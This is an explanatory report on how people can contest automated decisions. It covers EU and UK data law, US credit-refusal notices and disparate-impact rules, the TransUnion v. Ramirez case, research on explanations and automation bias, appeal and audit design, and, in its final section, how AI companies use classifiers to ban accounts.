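The package has moved slowly since then. A group of member states led by Germany and Poland blocked a compromise in June, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026). The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Parliament must adopt its own position before the two can negotiate, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026).

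Parliament's lead committees published a joint draft in June that largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). In October, Rudl expected Parliament to agree its position in February 2027 (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). That date now looks doubtful because the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in December, in *Digital Omnibus*, that the talks had paused over a split within the EPP, Parliament's largest group. Article 22 remains unchanged for now, and the early drafts from both institutions make a major loosening less likely than it seemed in 2025.

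### Britain's change

Britain kept the GDPR's text after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its version of Article 22. Under the new rules, which took effect in February 2026, organisations can generally make solely automated decisions with significant effects if they have a lawful reason to use the data, tell people about the decision, and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, remain more tightly restricted.

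For someone refused a loan, the difference between British and EU law may be small, because a European lender can often rely on the contract exception and must then offer similar safeguards. The change matters more for organisations that have no contract with the person. In the EU, a scoring company like SCHUFA needs consent or a specific law if lenders draw strongly on its scores, while a British one can rely on a wider range of grounds. British courts may take *SCHUFA* into account but do not have to follow it, so a British scoring company could also argue again that only the lender makes a decision.

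British law is clearer about which decisions count as solely automated. It includes any decision made without "meaningful human involvement", so an organisation can't avoid the safeguards by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The limited part that HMRC's staff played in the 2025 child benefit suspensions might well fail this new test. But ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful, and a broad definition would exclude many such decisions from the safeguards again.

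## Credit refusals and mistaken alerts in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, decades before the European right to an explanation. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets applicants see and correct the credit file that the lender relied on. Neither law gives applicants a general right to have a person reconsider the refusal.

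### What a refused applicant learns

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, sets out the first of these duties in *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of its Regulation B. A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either state its specific reasons in writing or tell the applicant that she can ask for them within 60 days. A lender that cuts an existing customer's credit has 30 days after the cut to notify her, so she may get no warning.

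The lender must give its principal reasons for the refusal. It can't just say that the applicant scored too low, failed its internal standards or had a bad credit report. If the applicant fails an automated score, the reasons must come from the factors in the score. If she passes but a loan officer turns her down, they must come from what the officer reviewed. Because the duty applies whether software or an employee makes the decision, she doesn't have to show that it was solely automated, unlike someone relying on Article 22 of the GDPR.

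The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a second notice if the lender relied even partly on a report from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's debts and payments. Under the U.S. Code, the lender must disclose any credit score it used, name the bureau, and state that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot explain it. It must also tell the applicant that she has 60 days to get a free copy of the report and can dispute anything in it. The German borrower in the *SCHUFA* case risked getting no useful answer from either company. American law avoids this by requiring the lender to explain the decision and the bureau to disclose its file.

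### From the refusal to a corrected file

Suppose the applicant from the European example seeks $6,000 from an American lender that uses the same formula. The software again estimates a 73% chance that she will repay, below the 85% that the lender requires. With the dispute procedure in the U.S. Code's *§ 1681i*, events could run like this:

1. The software refuses her application within seconds, but the lender sends its notice on day 30, just within the limit.
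2. The notice gives two reasons, "delinquent credit obligations" and "length of residence", and names the credit bureau.
3. She orders the free report and on day 40 finds a $140 electricity bill that belongs to the previous tenant. She disputes it and encloses her lease.
4. The bureau has five business days to pass the dispute and her evidence to the company that reported the debt. It has 30 days in all to investigate, or up to 45 if she sends more relevant information in that time.
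5. On day 70 the bureau deletes the debt. It has another five business days to send her the result, which takes her to about day 77.

At her request, the bureau must also tell the lender about the deletion, because the lender received the report within the past six months. But neither procedure requires the lender to reconsider her application. She has to reapply, and the refused application may count against her. In the lender's formula, one more recent application would lower her new estimate from 92% to 90%, so she would still get the loan, but eleven weeks late.

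The reinvestigation sensibly places the burden of proof on the bureau, which must delete the debt if it can't verify it. But verification can be weak, because an electricity company that checks its own database will find the same wrong name there and may confirm the debt. The bureau has to consider her lease, but if it believes the company, all she can do within this procedure is add a short statement to her file, which the bureau may limit to 100 words if it helps her write it. A lender's employee might read the statement, but it won't affect the result of a formula with four numerical inputs.

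### How software produces the reasons

The notice in this example was useful because the lender listed the debt. Whether a factor appears on the list, and how high, depends on how the lender measures its effect. The official comments on Regulation B accept two methods for credit scores. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. The table applies both methods to her, with invented averages:

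| Factor | Her points | Average, those who just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid debts | −1.5 | −0.9 | 0.6 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| Years at address | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Other applications | −0.6 | −0.45 | 0.15 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Years in job | 0.8 | 0.6 | None | 1.0 | 0.2 |

One method ranks the debt as the main reason for the refusal, while the other ranks her address first. The second method could also list her job as a reason, even though she has held it longer than the typical applicant who barely passed. She would not learn from either ranking that removing the debt alone would get her the loan.

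The calculation is harder for a complex model, in which the effect of one factor depends on the others. Suppose a recent move on its own lowers an applicant's estimated chance of repayment by 2 percentage points, and so does a new job, but the two together lower it by 20. The lender could attribute 2 points to the move or 18, depending on whether it considers the move before or after the job. A widely used method, Shapley values, averages the effect over every possible order, which gives each factor 10 points here. With 20 factors there are more than two quintillion orders, so software often has to estimate the average. The result is a fair way to rank the reasons, but it doesn't show that changing either factor alone would recover 18 of the 20 points.

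An accurate reason can also be of little help to the applicant. According to the CFPB, a lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". An applicant who has lived in the same building for six years might not guess that the lender's records show only one year. The CFPB's other example is "age of automobile", which a lender must disclose if it was a principal reason, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. That reason won't help her much, but it shows that the lender considers the age of applicants' cars, which a journalist or regulator may want to question.

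### The withdrawn circulars

In May 2022 the CFPB stated in Circular 2022-03 that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for refusing someone credit, as ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported. The next year, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) stated that a lender using AI may not rely on the checklist of reasons in the regulator's sample forms if none of them is the real reason. For example, a lender could not tick "insufficient income" if its software refused someone because of the shops where she used her card.

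The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. It also withdrew dozens of other documents that day, including a 2022 circular on what counts as a reasonable investigation of a disputed credit record.

The duty that the two circulars explained still applies. Their withdrawal did not change the underlying statutes, regulations or official interpretations, as the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, pointed out (NCLC, 2025). The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* still requires lenders to give reasons that accurately describe the factors they scored, and forbids them to leave out a principal one. To comply, a lender must therefore be able to identify those factors.

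Enforcement is more doubtful. NCLC quotes the CFPB as writing that it did not intend to prioritise enforcing such guidance while the withdrawal was pending. Applicants can sue lenders themselves, but someone given a false but plausible reason is unlikely to find out.

### Accurate notices and unequal errors

Lenders can send accurate refusal notices even when their software wrongly refuses one group more often than another. Unfair selection can go unnoticed in benefit appeals in the same way. Suppose two groups have 1,000 applicants each, and 800 in each group would repay. The software counts a short time at an address against applicants, and people in the second group move more often. Among those who would repay, it refuses 80 in the first group and 200 in the second. All 280 receive a correct notice, but none can tell from it that applicants who would repay were two and a half times as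 likely to be refused if they belonged to the second group.

Someone who collected all the notices would see "length of residence" repeatedly, but to detect the disparity they would also need to know who was approved and which group each applicant belonged to. Even the lender cannot count the 280, because it never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. It could estimate the number by lending to a random sample of applicants just below its cut-off.

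Until July 2026, Regulation B recognised liability for such disparities, known as disparate-impact liability. A practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group, such as women or a racial minority, could be unlawful even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The lender had a defence if the practice met a legitimate business need that a method with less unequal effects could not meet as well. If records of rent payments predicted repayment just as accurately as length of residence and halved the 200 wrong refusals, a lender that kept using length of residence risked losing in court.

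The CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. The regulation now states that "the Act does not provide that the 'effects test' applies", according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. A lender still breaks the law if it chooses a neutral-looking factor in order to disadvantage a group. In the CFPB's view, a lender does not break the law if it chooses length of residence for convenience and ignores the results.

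The CFPB argues that the statute bans discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics and does not mention effects. It also argues that liability for effects could push lenders into balancing applicants by race, which may be unconstitutional. NCLC replies that Congress modelled the law on a 1971 Supreme Court decision that recognised disparate impact in employment. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that courts no longer have to defer to a regulator's reading of a statute, so they can decide for themselves. The constitutional worry is reasonable if a lender adjusts its cut-offs until each group has the same refusal rate, but much weaker if the lender only replaces one predictor with another that works equally well.

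The change affects error detection as well as liability. The CFPB will no longer use statistical analysis of disparate impact to find discriminatory lending under the Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). Individual notices cannot replace that analysis. The CFPB acknowledged that some consumers may face reduced legal protections, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) by GAO, Congress's auditor.

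Other laws still cover some of these disparities. People can bring disparate-impact claims over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and some states allow them for other loans. Mortgage lenders are challenging New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule because they say it forces them toward race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The federal change also faces two lawsuits. Fair-housing advocates and others filed the first in Washington in May. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

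### The people TransUnion marked as possible terrorists

Lenders send notices to people they have already turned down. *TransUnion v. Ramirez* concerned a larger group, most of whom had a false alert in their credit files that no business had yet seen.

In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car at a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California. The dealership told him he could not buy on credit because his name was on the government's "terrorist list", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (2021). The alert came from TransUnion, a credit bureau. For businesses that chose an extra check, TransUnion's software compared customers' names with a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. It compared only first and last names, so it produced many false positives, according to the Supreme Court's *TransUnion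 LLC v. Ramirez*. Like the database matches that ended people's food aid in Michigan, an alert showed only that two records matched.

Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts. A jury found that TransUnion had broken the Fair Credit Reporting Act and awarded the class about $60 million, or roughly $7,300 per person. An appeals court reduced the total to $40 million.

In June 2021 the Supreme Court overturned that award by five votes to four. It held that people can claim damages in federal court only if they have suffered a concrete harm similar to one that American courts have traditionally recognised. Telling a business that a customer may be a terrorist resembles defamation, which requires that someone else receive the false statement. During the seven months the case covered, TransUnion had sent businesses reports with alerts about only 1,853 members of the class. The alerts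 about the other 6,332 were in TransUnion's internal files, and the majority compared them to a defamatory letter kept in its writer's desk drawer. BCLP's *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) quotes the finding that these people had not shown that the risk of harm they faced ever materialised.

Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, joined by three other justices. He pointed out that the jury had found a violation of each person's rights, which he considered enough for them to sue, Courthouse News reported.

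The majority's distinction makes some sense because damages are meant to compensate for loss, and an alert that nobody sees may cause none. But the same careless matching produced all 8,185 alerts, and people could claim only if a business happened to request their report within seven months. If the alerts had stayed in place and every person had faced the same constant chance of a request, TransUnion would have sent out alerts for about 36% of the class within a year and 73% within three years. The ruling also weakens the incentive to match carefully, because the company pays 77% less at the same award per person.

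People with a false alert on their credit record can dispute it even if they have not been refused credit, and the bureau must delete anything it cannot verify. The Supreme Court also accepted that a person can ask a court to prevent a sufficiently imminent harm. But people can use these remedies only if they know about the alert, and the majority noted that there was no evidence the 6,332 did. The CFPB issued guidance against name-only matching in November 2021 but withdrew it in 2025.

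American law already has an earlier form of notice for job applicants. When a credit bureau gives an employer public records that could keep someone from getting a job, such as an arrest or a conviction, the U.S. Code requires the bureau either to notify the person at that time or to keep strict procedures to ensure that the records are complete and up to date. Notice would be the better choice for alerts based on names alone, because an entry on a terrorist list can be complete and up to date and still describe somebody else.

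## Which explanations, reviews and appeals correct errors

Someone who faces a wrong penalty, suspension or refusal can usually ask for an explanation, a human review or an appeal. The cases so far show that each of these misses some errors, and research helps to explain why.

### What a counterfactual explanation can reveal

The refusal letter in the European credit example contained several counterfactual explanations, each describing a change to the inputs that would have changed the software's output. Organisations can produce them with little effort by trying different inputs, without examining the model's internal workings, and most people find them easy to understand.

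Explanations of what would have changed a decision are most useful to someone who accepts the decision and wants a better one next time. Someone who thinks the decision was wrong needs evidence of a mistake. Suppose software flags a benefit claimant who pays €810 a month in rent, but would not have flagged her at €800. If such a small difference should not matter, the software must be wrong about one of the two cases. But the mistake may be that it would not flag her at €800, in which case the flag at €810 is correct.

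*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) proves that even when people's intuitions about similar cases are sound, a counterfactual explanation can reveal only that there is an error somewhere near the person's case. The same limit applies to a popular method that estimates whether each factor raised or lowered a score. For example, the method might reveal that asking for a larger loan improves an applicant's chances. That is suspicious, but most models have flaws like this somewhere, and the refusal may still be right.

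Huang and Grote (2026) go through several kinds of mistake in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* and are also pessimistic. In one example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. If the bank told her the ratio she needed, she would notice the error, because she could work out that she already meets it. But many counterfactuals are true at once, and the bank might instead tell her that she would have got a mortgage for a cheaper house. The bank could more simply show her the ratio in its records.

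In another example, hospital software predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is likely to develop chronic fatigue. The explanation is that the software would not have predicted this if he ate meat. The pattern is reasonable for most vegans, who may get too little iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much. The explanation helps him only if he knows enough medicine to see why the pattern does not fit him.

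An organisation that chooses which counterfactual to disclose can also hide an embarrassing one. It could tell a rejected black woman that another year's experience would have earned her a job interview, without disclosing that being a white man would have earned her one too. A test that changes only her race or only her sex might not reveal this, because the software could also reject white women and black men.

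### Evidence that can change a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people who contest a decision need four things: the input values the software used, information on whether equally good models disagree about their case, a limited number of test queries, and a way to add facts.

The input values matter most when the record is wrong. If Aisha can prove her real debts and the software approves her once the bank corrects the record, the bank has no good reason to keep refusing her. Test queries let her check whether the correction would change the decision before she collects the documents. They also let her choose which counterfactuals to examine.

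*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes detailed rules for letting people test how changes to their information would affect a decision. They could run up to 50 queries on the version of the model that made the decision. In an invented example, hiring software gives Maria, aged 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference but would not automatically have to hire her.

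Stewart expects the cap to stop people from reconstructing the model. If the formula is as simple as the one in the credit example, the interface should also leave out the percentages, as the refusal letter could. For fraud detection, Stewart would let only licensed representatives run queries. The organisation could cheat too, by making its software behave better during tests than on real applications, so regulators would need to run their own unannounced tests.

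Disagreement between models is less familiar. Developers can often train many models on the same data that perform equally well but differ because of arbitrary choices, such as a random starting point. Suppose ten such models assess an applicant, and seven refuse her while three approve. Whatever the right answer is, at least three of the ten are wrong about her. If *q* is the share of models that refuse, then

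chance that a randomly chosen model is wrong ≥ the smaller of *q* and 1 − *q*

This is only a minimum, because all ten models could agree and still be wrong if they learned from the same faulty records. Freiesleben and colleagues think disagreement can be enough to reverse a decision. But if the models split seven to three in favour of refusing a loan, the refusal may well be right, so the split seems a better reason for an employee to study the file than to approve the loan.

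Letting people add facts to their case brings in information the software never considered. A student whose work is flagged for cheating might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that extra evidence does not increase the average number of mistakes made by a decision-maker who uses all evidence perfectly. Real officials are imperfect, and a persuasive but irrelevant story may mislead them, but that is a reason to train them rather than to refuse such evidence.

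All this costs money. The authors' reply is that an organisation that can't support people in contesting its decisions should perhaps not automate them.

### Enough to start a review, or enough to reverse

How much evidence a person needs depends on what they are asking for. Huang and Grote distinguish information that should trigger a review from information that should overturn the decision. To trigger a review, a person would have to show only a serious possibility of error. One way to apply the distinction is:

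| What the person can show | Enough to start a review? | Enough to reverse the measure? |
|---|---|---|
| A trivial change would have produced a different result | Yes | No |
| Equally good models disagree | Yes | Rarely on its own |
| A recorded fact is wrong | Yes | Yes, if correcting it changes the result |
| A different race or sex would have changed the result | Yes | Often, if the law forbids using it |
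| The software ignored a relevant fact | Yes | If the fact outweighs the other evidence |

The lower standard for opening a review makes sense because the organisation holds most of the records. If people had to prove an error before anyone opened the file, those who most needed the records would have the most trouble getting them. A missed error can also lead to someone losing their home, which is a more serious harm than spending some staff time on an unnecessary review.

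Stewart's survey of 168 legal disputes over algorithms gives some support to the view that access to evidence matters more than explanation. Claimants with at least partial access to evidence won 101 of 109 resolved cases, while those without it won one of 11. Among those with access, a detailed explanation made almost no difference. The four claimants who received a detailed explanation but no evidence all lost.

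These figures do not prove that access helps claimants win. Lawyers avoid cases they cannot prove, and people with strong claims may find it easier to get evidence, as Stewart acknowledges. Stewart also classified every case alone, and in borderline cases counted claimants as having partial access if they could make specific, testable allegations. Such allegations are more likely to succeed anyway, so the definition builds in part of the result. The one win without access came in California in 2021, when public and political pressure reversed mass lockouts from an unemployment benefits system.

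### Do reviewers notice the computer's mistakes?

A review triggered by good evidence still fails if the reviewer defers to the software regardless of that evidence. This tendency is called automation bias, and Citron blamed it for many of the wrong decisions in American benefits systems. It can lead a reviewer to accept a wrong flag despite evidence against it, or to overlook a problem because the software did not flag it. A reviewer who follows an accurate system will usually be right, so relying on software is not in itself a bias.

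Some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans using suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Correct suggestions probably improved the radiologists' accuracy, so these gaps overstate how much wrong suggestions reduced it compared with no advice.

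Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) that people were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, who made decisions about teachers' jobs with the help of these predictions. The last group were civil servants. Participants may still have relied too much on the predictions, because people can defer too much to experts as well. The civil servants also took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, when they had good reason to distrust algorithms.

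Officials doing their ordinary work can also catch errors. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied staff who screened calls about possible child abuse and neglect in Pennsylvania. A technical fault had made the software show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

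The results may differ because the reviewers had different kinds of evidence. The call screeners had information about the family that could plainly contradict a score, while classifying a breast scan often takes fine judgement, which a confident suggestion can sway. If so, reviewers should do fairly well when a payslip or a lease can settle the matter, and badly when they have only the flag.

An organisation can measure how often human review catches false flags by adding files it knows to be false flags to the reviewers' work without telling them which ones they are. If it adds 50 such files to a week's work and the reviewers clear only 20, review is catching 40% of false flags. The organisation could also ask reviewers to record their own view of the evidence before they see the risk score.

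### Four minutes per flag

Even an unbiased reviewer needs enough time to check each flag. Suppose software produces 10,000 flags a week and an organisation has 20 reviewers who each work 35 hours. They have 42,000 minutes, or 4.2 minutes per flag, with nothing left for breaks, training or telephone calls. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, they can check only 2,100 flags a week. Checking all 10,000 properly would take 96 reviewers.

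The table compares ways of using the 20 reviewers. It assumes that 31% of flags are correct, as in the earlier welfare example, and that reviewers never clear a correct one. A quick look clears 30% of the false flags, and a proper check clears 80%. The 30% and 80% figures are invented.

| How the organisation uses its reviewers | Wrong measures a week | Correct measures a week |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 6,900 | 3,100 |
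| A quick look at every flag | 4,830 | 3,100 |
| A proper check of 2,100 flags, and measures for all the others without a check | 5,741 | 3,100 |
| A proper check of 2,100 flags, and no measure for the others | 290 | 651 |

The fourth option protects people best, but it leaves 2,449 correct flags without action. Under the second, a person sees every file, yet the organisation still imposes more wrong measures than correct ones. With these numbers, the organisation cannot both review every flag properly and impose thousands of measures a week.

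Reducing the number of flags would give reviewers more time for each one. If an automatic comparison with a second database removed half of the flags before anyone opened a file, reviewers would have 8.4 minutes for each of the rest. A higher threshold for flagging would also help, but the software would then miss more real cases. An organisation that promises human review should therefore publish the number of flags and the average time staff spend on each.

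### Who appeals

Appeals are supposed to correct errors that reviewers miss, but they can do so only if people use them. To appeal, a person has to receive the notice, understand it, believe that a challenge could succeed, find the documents and have enough time and money to continue. People also weigh the amount at stake, as YouTube's uploaders seem to do.

Gilman cites figures showing that an average of 44.8% of people accused in American food-stamp fraud cases waive their right to a hearing, and that 67% do in Colorado. She links the waivers to the fact that most people in such cases have no lawyer, though some may waive because they know they broke the rules. Those who attend may face a low standard of proof in practice. A Colorado study found judges inferring intent to commit fraud from evidence as slight as a signature on a complex 16-page application.

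The overturn rate depends on who appeals as much as on how many decisions are wrong. Suppose two agencies each impose 10,000 penalties, of which 500 are appealed and 300 overturned, a rate of 60%. At the first agency, 300 penalties were wrong and all of them were appealed. At the second, 3,000 were wrong but only 300 of those were appealed. The published figures are identical, although the second agency made ten times as many mistakes.

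The overturn rate can also rise or fall without any change in the quality of the original decisions. If an agency makes its appeal form harder to complete, people with weak cases may give up first, which raises the rate. If it quietly settles the strongest appeals before a hearing, the rate falls. If the people who hear appeals defer to the software, almost nobody wins and the system looks accurate even if it isn't.

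### Re-checking the cases nobody appealed

The best way to find out how many unappealed penalties, suspensions and refusals were wrong is to check a random sample of them. An agency would give the full case files to reviewers who took no part in the original decisions. The reviewers would request any missing documents, preferably from employers and other agencies so that the work does not fall on the person affected.

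Suppose 20,000 people did not appeal, and reviewers find errors in 80 of a random sample of 400. The estimated error rate is 20%. If *p* is that rate and *n* the sample size, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8/400) ≈ 3.9 percentage points

So the true rate is probably between about 16% and 24%, which means 3,200 to 4,800 wrong measures that no appeal would have revealed. The margin for a sample of 400 is at most about 4.9 points, and halving it requires four times as many cases. If the reviewers found no errors, the agency could be fairly confident that the rate was below 0.75%.

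Even at two hours per file, 400 checks take 800 hours, slightly more than a week's work for the 20 reviewers. An agency could spare that time once or twice a year.

A sample of 400 gives much weaker evidence about small groups within it. If 40 of the people sampled live in one region and the error rate there is also 20%, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way. An agency that suspects a regional problem, such as the one with travel records in Northern Ireland, should draw extra cases from that region.

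People who do not reply are a bigger difficulty than the arithmetic. Suppose reviewers can settle only 300 of the 400 sampled cases and find 60 of those wrong. The error rate in the sample is 15% if every unsettled measure was correct and 40% if every one was wrong. The agency should publish that range instead of treating a missing reply as proof that it was right, and look harder for evidence in the 100 unsettled cases.

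### Individual rights or better systems

Legal scholars disagree about whether individual challenges should be so central. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that Americans should have a right to contest AI decisions in addition to system-wide regulation. They model it on due process and classify possible designs by whether the law sets precise rules or broad standards, and whether it regulates only the procedure or also gives people substantive rights. American copyright law, for example, sets precise steps and deadlines for a takedown dispute, while the GDPR specifies little about how a person may contest an automated decision. Precise rules are easier to apply to millions of cases, while broad standards adapt better to unusual ones but let the organisation design a procedure that suits itself.

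Cary Coglianese, an American scholar of administrative law, is more optimistic about automation. He compares an algorithm to a thermometer. An inspector who fines a company for storing food at the wrong temperature doesn't have to explain how the thermometer works, only show that it is accurate. He also points out how inconsistent people are. A 2011 study found that among the 15 most active judges in one office that handled disability benefits, some approved fewer than 10% of claims and others more than 90%. If software is more accurate and consistent, a right to a human decision could leave people worse off. He would instead guarantee them contact with someone who listens and can help.

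The inconsistency is a serious problem, and hearings do not deserve automatic trust. But the thermometer comparison is limited, because an inspector can check a thermometer against a known temperature, while an agency often has only past officials' decisions to check its software against. If those officials wrongly refused a certain kind of claimant, software that repeats their mistake will pass the test. Test cases written by independent experts, as Citron proposes, would avoid this.

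*Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues that hearings have purposes besides accuracy, and that in all but the most trivial or routine cases, people should be able to explain their case, have a human judge it, receive reasons and appeal. The chapter draws on the idea that judges should be people who could one day be in the position of the person they are judging. A machine cannot lose its income or go to prison, so it can't understand from experience what its decision means.

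The chapter also argues that people should not be able to sell these rights. Its example is a state that offers disability claimants an extra $20 a month if they let software monitor their social media and end their benefits without appeal. Courts have good reason to refuse to enforce such a deal, even if some would call it a free choice, because a person who needs $20 badly enough to sign could not cope with a wrongful cut-off.

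The disagreement is sharpest if the software is more accurate than officials. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 800 of 10,000 eligible claimants and software wrongly refuses 400. Coglianese's argument favours the software, while the other side holds that a human judgment has value even when it is less accurate. One compromise is to let software approve claims but require a person to make every refusal. Officials would then review the claims of the 400 eligible people whom the software would have refused, and might approve many of them. But officials need the time and independence to disagree with the software, or they will confirm the same 400 wrongful refusals.

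Gilman doubts that individual rights can repair a faulty system, and cites the MiDAS litigation as an example. In *Cahoo*, the federal suit over MiDAS, a judge refused to let the plaintiffs represent everyone affected, and only a few people remained in the case. Two contractors paid them $180,000 in total. The appeals court had let the claims against state officials go ahead in 2019, but in 2023 it ruled for the officials. It held that the fraud findings led to the collection of past payments, not the termination of current benefits, so the officials had not violated a clearly established right. The judges agreed that it made no sense to let a program decide whether someone had meant to commit fraud, but treated this as a failure of policy, not of constitutional law.

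Gilman also cites Aziz Huq, another legal scholar, who argues that a hearing officer is unlikely to discover that the developers chose bad training data or the wrong outcome to predict, and could not fix either problem. Gilman still considers a hearing before a person essential, partly because it treats the claimant with dignity, but thinks Kaminski and Urban are too optimistic about what happens at real hearings. Kaminski and Urban also want system-wide rules, so they and Gilman differ mainly over how much a hearing can achieve. That depends on the error, because a claimant can correct a wrong address better than any auditor but has almost no chance of finding a wrong weight in a formula.

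### Audits, automatic pauses and systemic remedies

Gilman wants agencies to test fraud software before launch and audit it throughout its life. They would have to publish the number of accusations, how many proved false and how the results differed between groups. Software companies would pay a penalty for unfounded accusations. That could encourage them to be careful, but if false accusations were discovered only through appeals, a company would pay less when fewer people appealed. Basing the penalty on a re-check of randomly selected accusations would be better.

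Audits can reveal patterns that individual appeals miss, but they do not settle individual cases. As Stewart observes, a finding that a system disadvantages a group by a few percentage points does not show whether a particular applicant was wrongly refused. It can, however, justify reopening everyone's case. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes giving groups a right to contest AI systems. A tenants' or claimants' organisation could then challenge a system, as civil society groups did with SyRI, without first finding a member who could prove a personal loss.

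An annual audit may find errors too late. An agency can limit the damage by deciding in advance when it will pause new measures. Suppose it tolerates an error rate of 5%, re-checks 100 random measures each week and pauses all new ones if at least 10 are wrong. If the true rate stays at 5%, chance alone would cause a pause in about 3% of weeks. If the rate jumps to 15%, the rule has about a 94% chance of triggering a pause in the first week. Staff can keep checking flags during the pause while people continue to receive their payments.

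Setting the rule before launch is important because officials who have promised savings will find reasons to continue. HMRC, for instance, opened more child benefit enquiries than ever in the week after it realised something was wrong. A pause is less suitable where delay could cause severe harm, as with intimate images. The platform could instead keep removing images but bring in more reviewers to reconsider the removals quickly.

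Pausing a system does not help the people it has already harmed. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that remedies should correct both outcomes and rules. In a systemic remedy, the agency finds and corrects the cause, identifies every measure that the same cause may have affected, and reverses or re-decides those measures without waiting for anyone to apply. It also returns the money and notifies any debt collector or credit bureau that received the false information. The agency cannot do any of this without the kind of audit trail that Citron proposed.

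Agencies may object that a general reversal also benefits people who had no valid complaint. Suppose a faulty rule contributed to 5,000 debts of €500 each, of which 4,000 were wrong. Cancelling all of them would give up €500,000 that people owed, while leaving each debt in place until the person appeals would keep people liable for €2 million that they did not owe. The agency could suspend collection of all 5,000 debts, repay what it has already taken, and issue new debts only where it can prove that the person owes the money. If checking each case took 20 minutes, the 20 reviewers would finish in about two and a half weeks.

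## Automated account bans by AI companies

AI companies monitor how people use their models and can end a user's access. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both use software to check whether what people type breaks their rules. Both can close an account before the user has a chance to respond, and OpenAI sometimes reports a user to the police.

### From detection to appeal

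Much of this software consists of classifiers, which sort material into categories such as allowed and prohibited. Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models. Several can run on the same conversation at once, each checking for one kind of violation, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026).

A flag may first lead to a warning. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* describes the warning as an opportunity to change how one uses the service, and the user can appeal it. If the violations continue, OpenAI may close the account. It also closes accounts for other reasons, such as failing to complete an identity check. Anthropic bans people for repeated violations, signing up from a location it doesn't serve and breaking its terms of service.

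The table compares the rest of the procedure, based mainly on Anthropic's help page and OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Human review before a ban | Not stated | Staff "may" review flagged content |
| What the user learns | No promise of details | OpenAI "may" give details and reasons |
| How to appeal | A form, after logging in to the banned account | A link in the ban email, or an online form |
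| Getting a copy of one's data | A download, which Anthropic may restrict after some violations | A request through the privacy portal |
| Worldwide totals | Bans, appeals and reversals | None for bans or appeals |

OpenAI makes a firmer promise in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations in context. But that document is about violence, so a user banned for suspected hacking can't be sure the promise applies to them.

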